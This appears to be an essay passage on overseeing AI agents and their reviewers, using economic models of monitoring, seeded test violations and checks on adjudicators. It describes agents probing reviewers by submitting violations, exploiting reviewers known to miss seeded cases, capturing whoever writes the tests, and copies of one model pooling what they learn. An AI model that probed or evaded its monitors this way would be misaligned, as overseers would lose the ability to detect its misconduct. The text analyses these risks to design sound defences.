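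### Agents that test their reviewers

An agent can run its own tests by submitting violations and seeing which ones pass. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models this process. In the model, neither the agent nor the monitor knows whether the monitor can detect misconduct. A capable monitor sometimes detects it and an incapable one never does, so every violation that passes is evidence that the monitor is incapable.

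Suppose there is initially a 60 per cent chance that the monitor is capable, and a capable monitor catches half of all violations. After three violations pass undetected, the chance that she is capable has fallen to

0.6 × 0.5³ / (0.6 × 0.5³ + 0.4) ≈ 16 per cent

An agent that considered only its immediate gain would misbehave whenever

p < B/(λK)

where p is the chance that the monitor is capable, B is what the agent gains from misconduct per unit of time, λ is the rate at which a capable monitor detects it, and K is the penalty. If the monitor keeps up her skills, an agent that plans ahead will misbehave even when p is somewhat above this level, because it also gains information it can use later.

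The monitor also becomes discouraged when she finds nothing while misconduct continues. She comes to doubt her ability and stops maintaining her skills. She also lets them decline if she is so good that the agent behaves, because in the model she is rewarded only for catching misconduct.

Seeded cases could help with both problems, although the model does not include them. They give a good reviewer something to find when the agent behaves, and they can show the company that a reviewer's skills are declining before the agent discovers it. The model is relevant even if an AI agent does not reason about its reviewer, because if its training rewards approval, the kinds of violation that pass review will become more common.

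The company has to guard its test results. With a list of reviewers who miss many seeded violations, the agent or the people who run it would know whom to approach.

Marinovic and Szydlowski also consider a monitor who oversees several agents. If she can trace each violation to the agent responsible, misconduct falls, because each agent leaves some of the risky testing to the others. If she can punish only the whole group, misconduct rises. The first result depends on the agents pursuing separate interests. Several copies of one model run by the same team would probably share what they learned and behave more like a single agent.

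### Who checks the checkers

An agent could also try to capture whoever writes the seeded cases, chooses the samples and interprets the results. Leonid Hurwicz's 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, is about this problem. The question goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who, as Rahman recounts, argued that a husband can't secure his wife's fidelity by having someone guard her.

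Adding levels of checkers creates a manageable amount of extra work. If each level re-examines 5 per cent of the decisions below it, 10,000 reviews lead to 500 checks, then 25, then one or two. The greater risk is that every level makes the same mistakes. If all the checkers learned about refunds from the agent's own documentation, more levels will do little to catch errors in it.

Rahman offers a theoretical reason why the chain of checkers can end. The principal can stage violations to discourage neglect that changes what the monitor reports. Nobody needs to prevent a shortcut that leaves the reports exactly as they would have been after a proper check, because the monitor is still doing the job. In practice, the company can't test for every fault, so an engineer's shortcut may look harmless until a new kind of fault appears.

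The person at the top of the chain also needs a reason to be honest. In one version of Rahman's contract, the monitor and two workers pay each other sums that always add up to zero, so the principal neither gains nor loses from any report and has no reason to misstate one. The company can approximate this by putting a small team in charge of the tests, one that gains nothing from faster releases or a high number of flags. It should also compare the team's findings with what happens after release. For example, bank statements will show whether the software refunded customers twice, even if the reviewers and their checkers missed it.

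### Protecting adjudicators from the checks

Anyone who monitors an adjudicator can also put pressure on her. The senior engineer who hears appeals sometimes has to overrule the company's own reviewers, and a manager who dislikes her rulings could use her statistics against her. Suppose she upholds 30 of 100 appeals, all of them correctly, and the manager points out that her colleagues uphold only 20. If she lowers her rate to match theirs, her figures will look more normal, but she will have refused ten sound appeals.

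The gap between the Miami judges was surely unfair to some applicants, so leaving adjudicators unchecked is not a good answer either. But a target for approval rates would only make the judges' totals more alike, without making them more likely to grant the right cases.

A company can check adjudicators without telling them how to rule. It can plant test appeals with clear answers among the real ones, and have other adjudicators, rather than managers, decide a random sample of cases again. It should set no target for outcomes and comment only on methods, such as when an adjudicator accepts a claim about the code without having anyone test it. A second opinion should not overturn a ruling by itself. Anyone who thinks the ruling was wrong should challenge it openly through the appeals process. An adjudicator should be removed only for a pattern of problems over many cases, and the person who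 decides should be outside both the agent's team and the department that wants its changes approved.

A company can bias an AI adjudicator by changing its instructions or retraining it until it gives the answers the company prefers, much as it could pressure a human adjudicator by threatening their job. The company should record the reason for every change to the adjudicator's instructions or training, and test the old and new versions on the same seeded appeals before the new one decides any cases.
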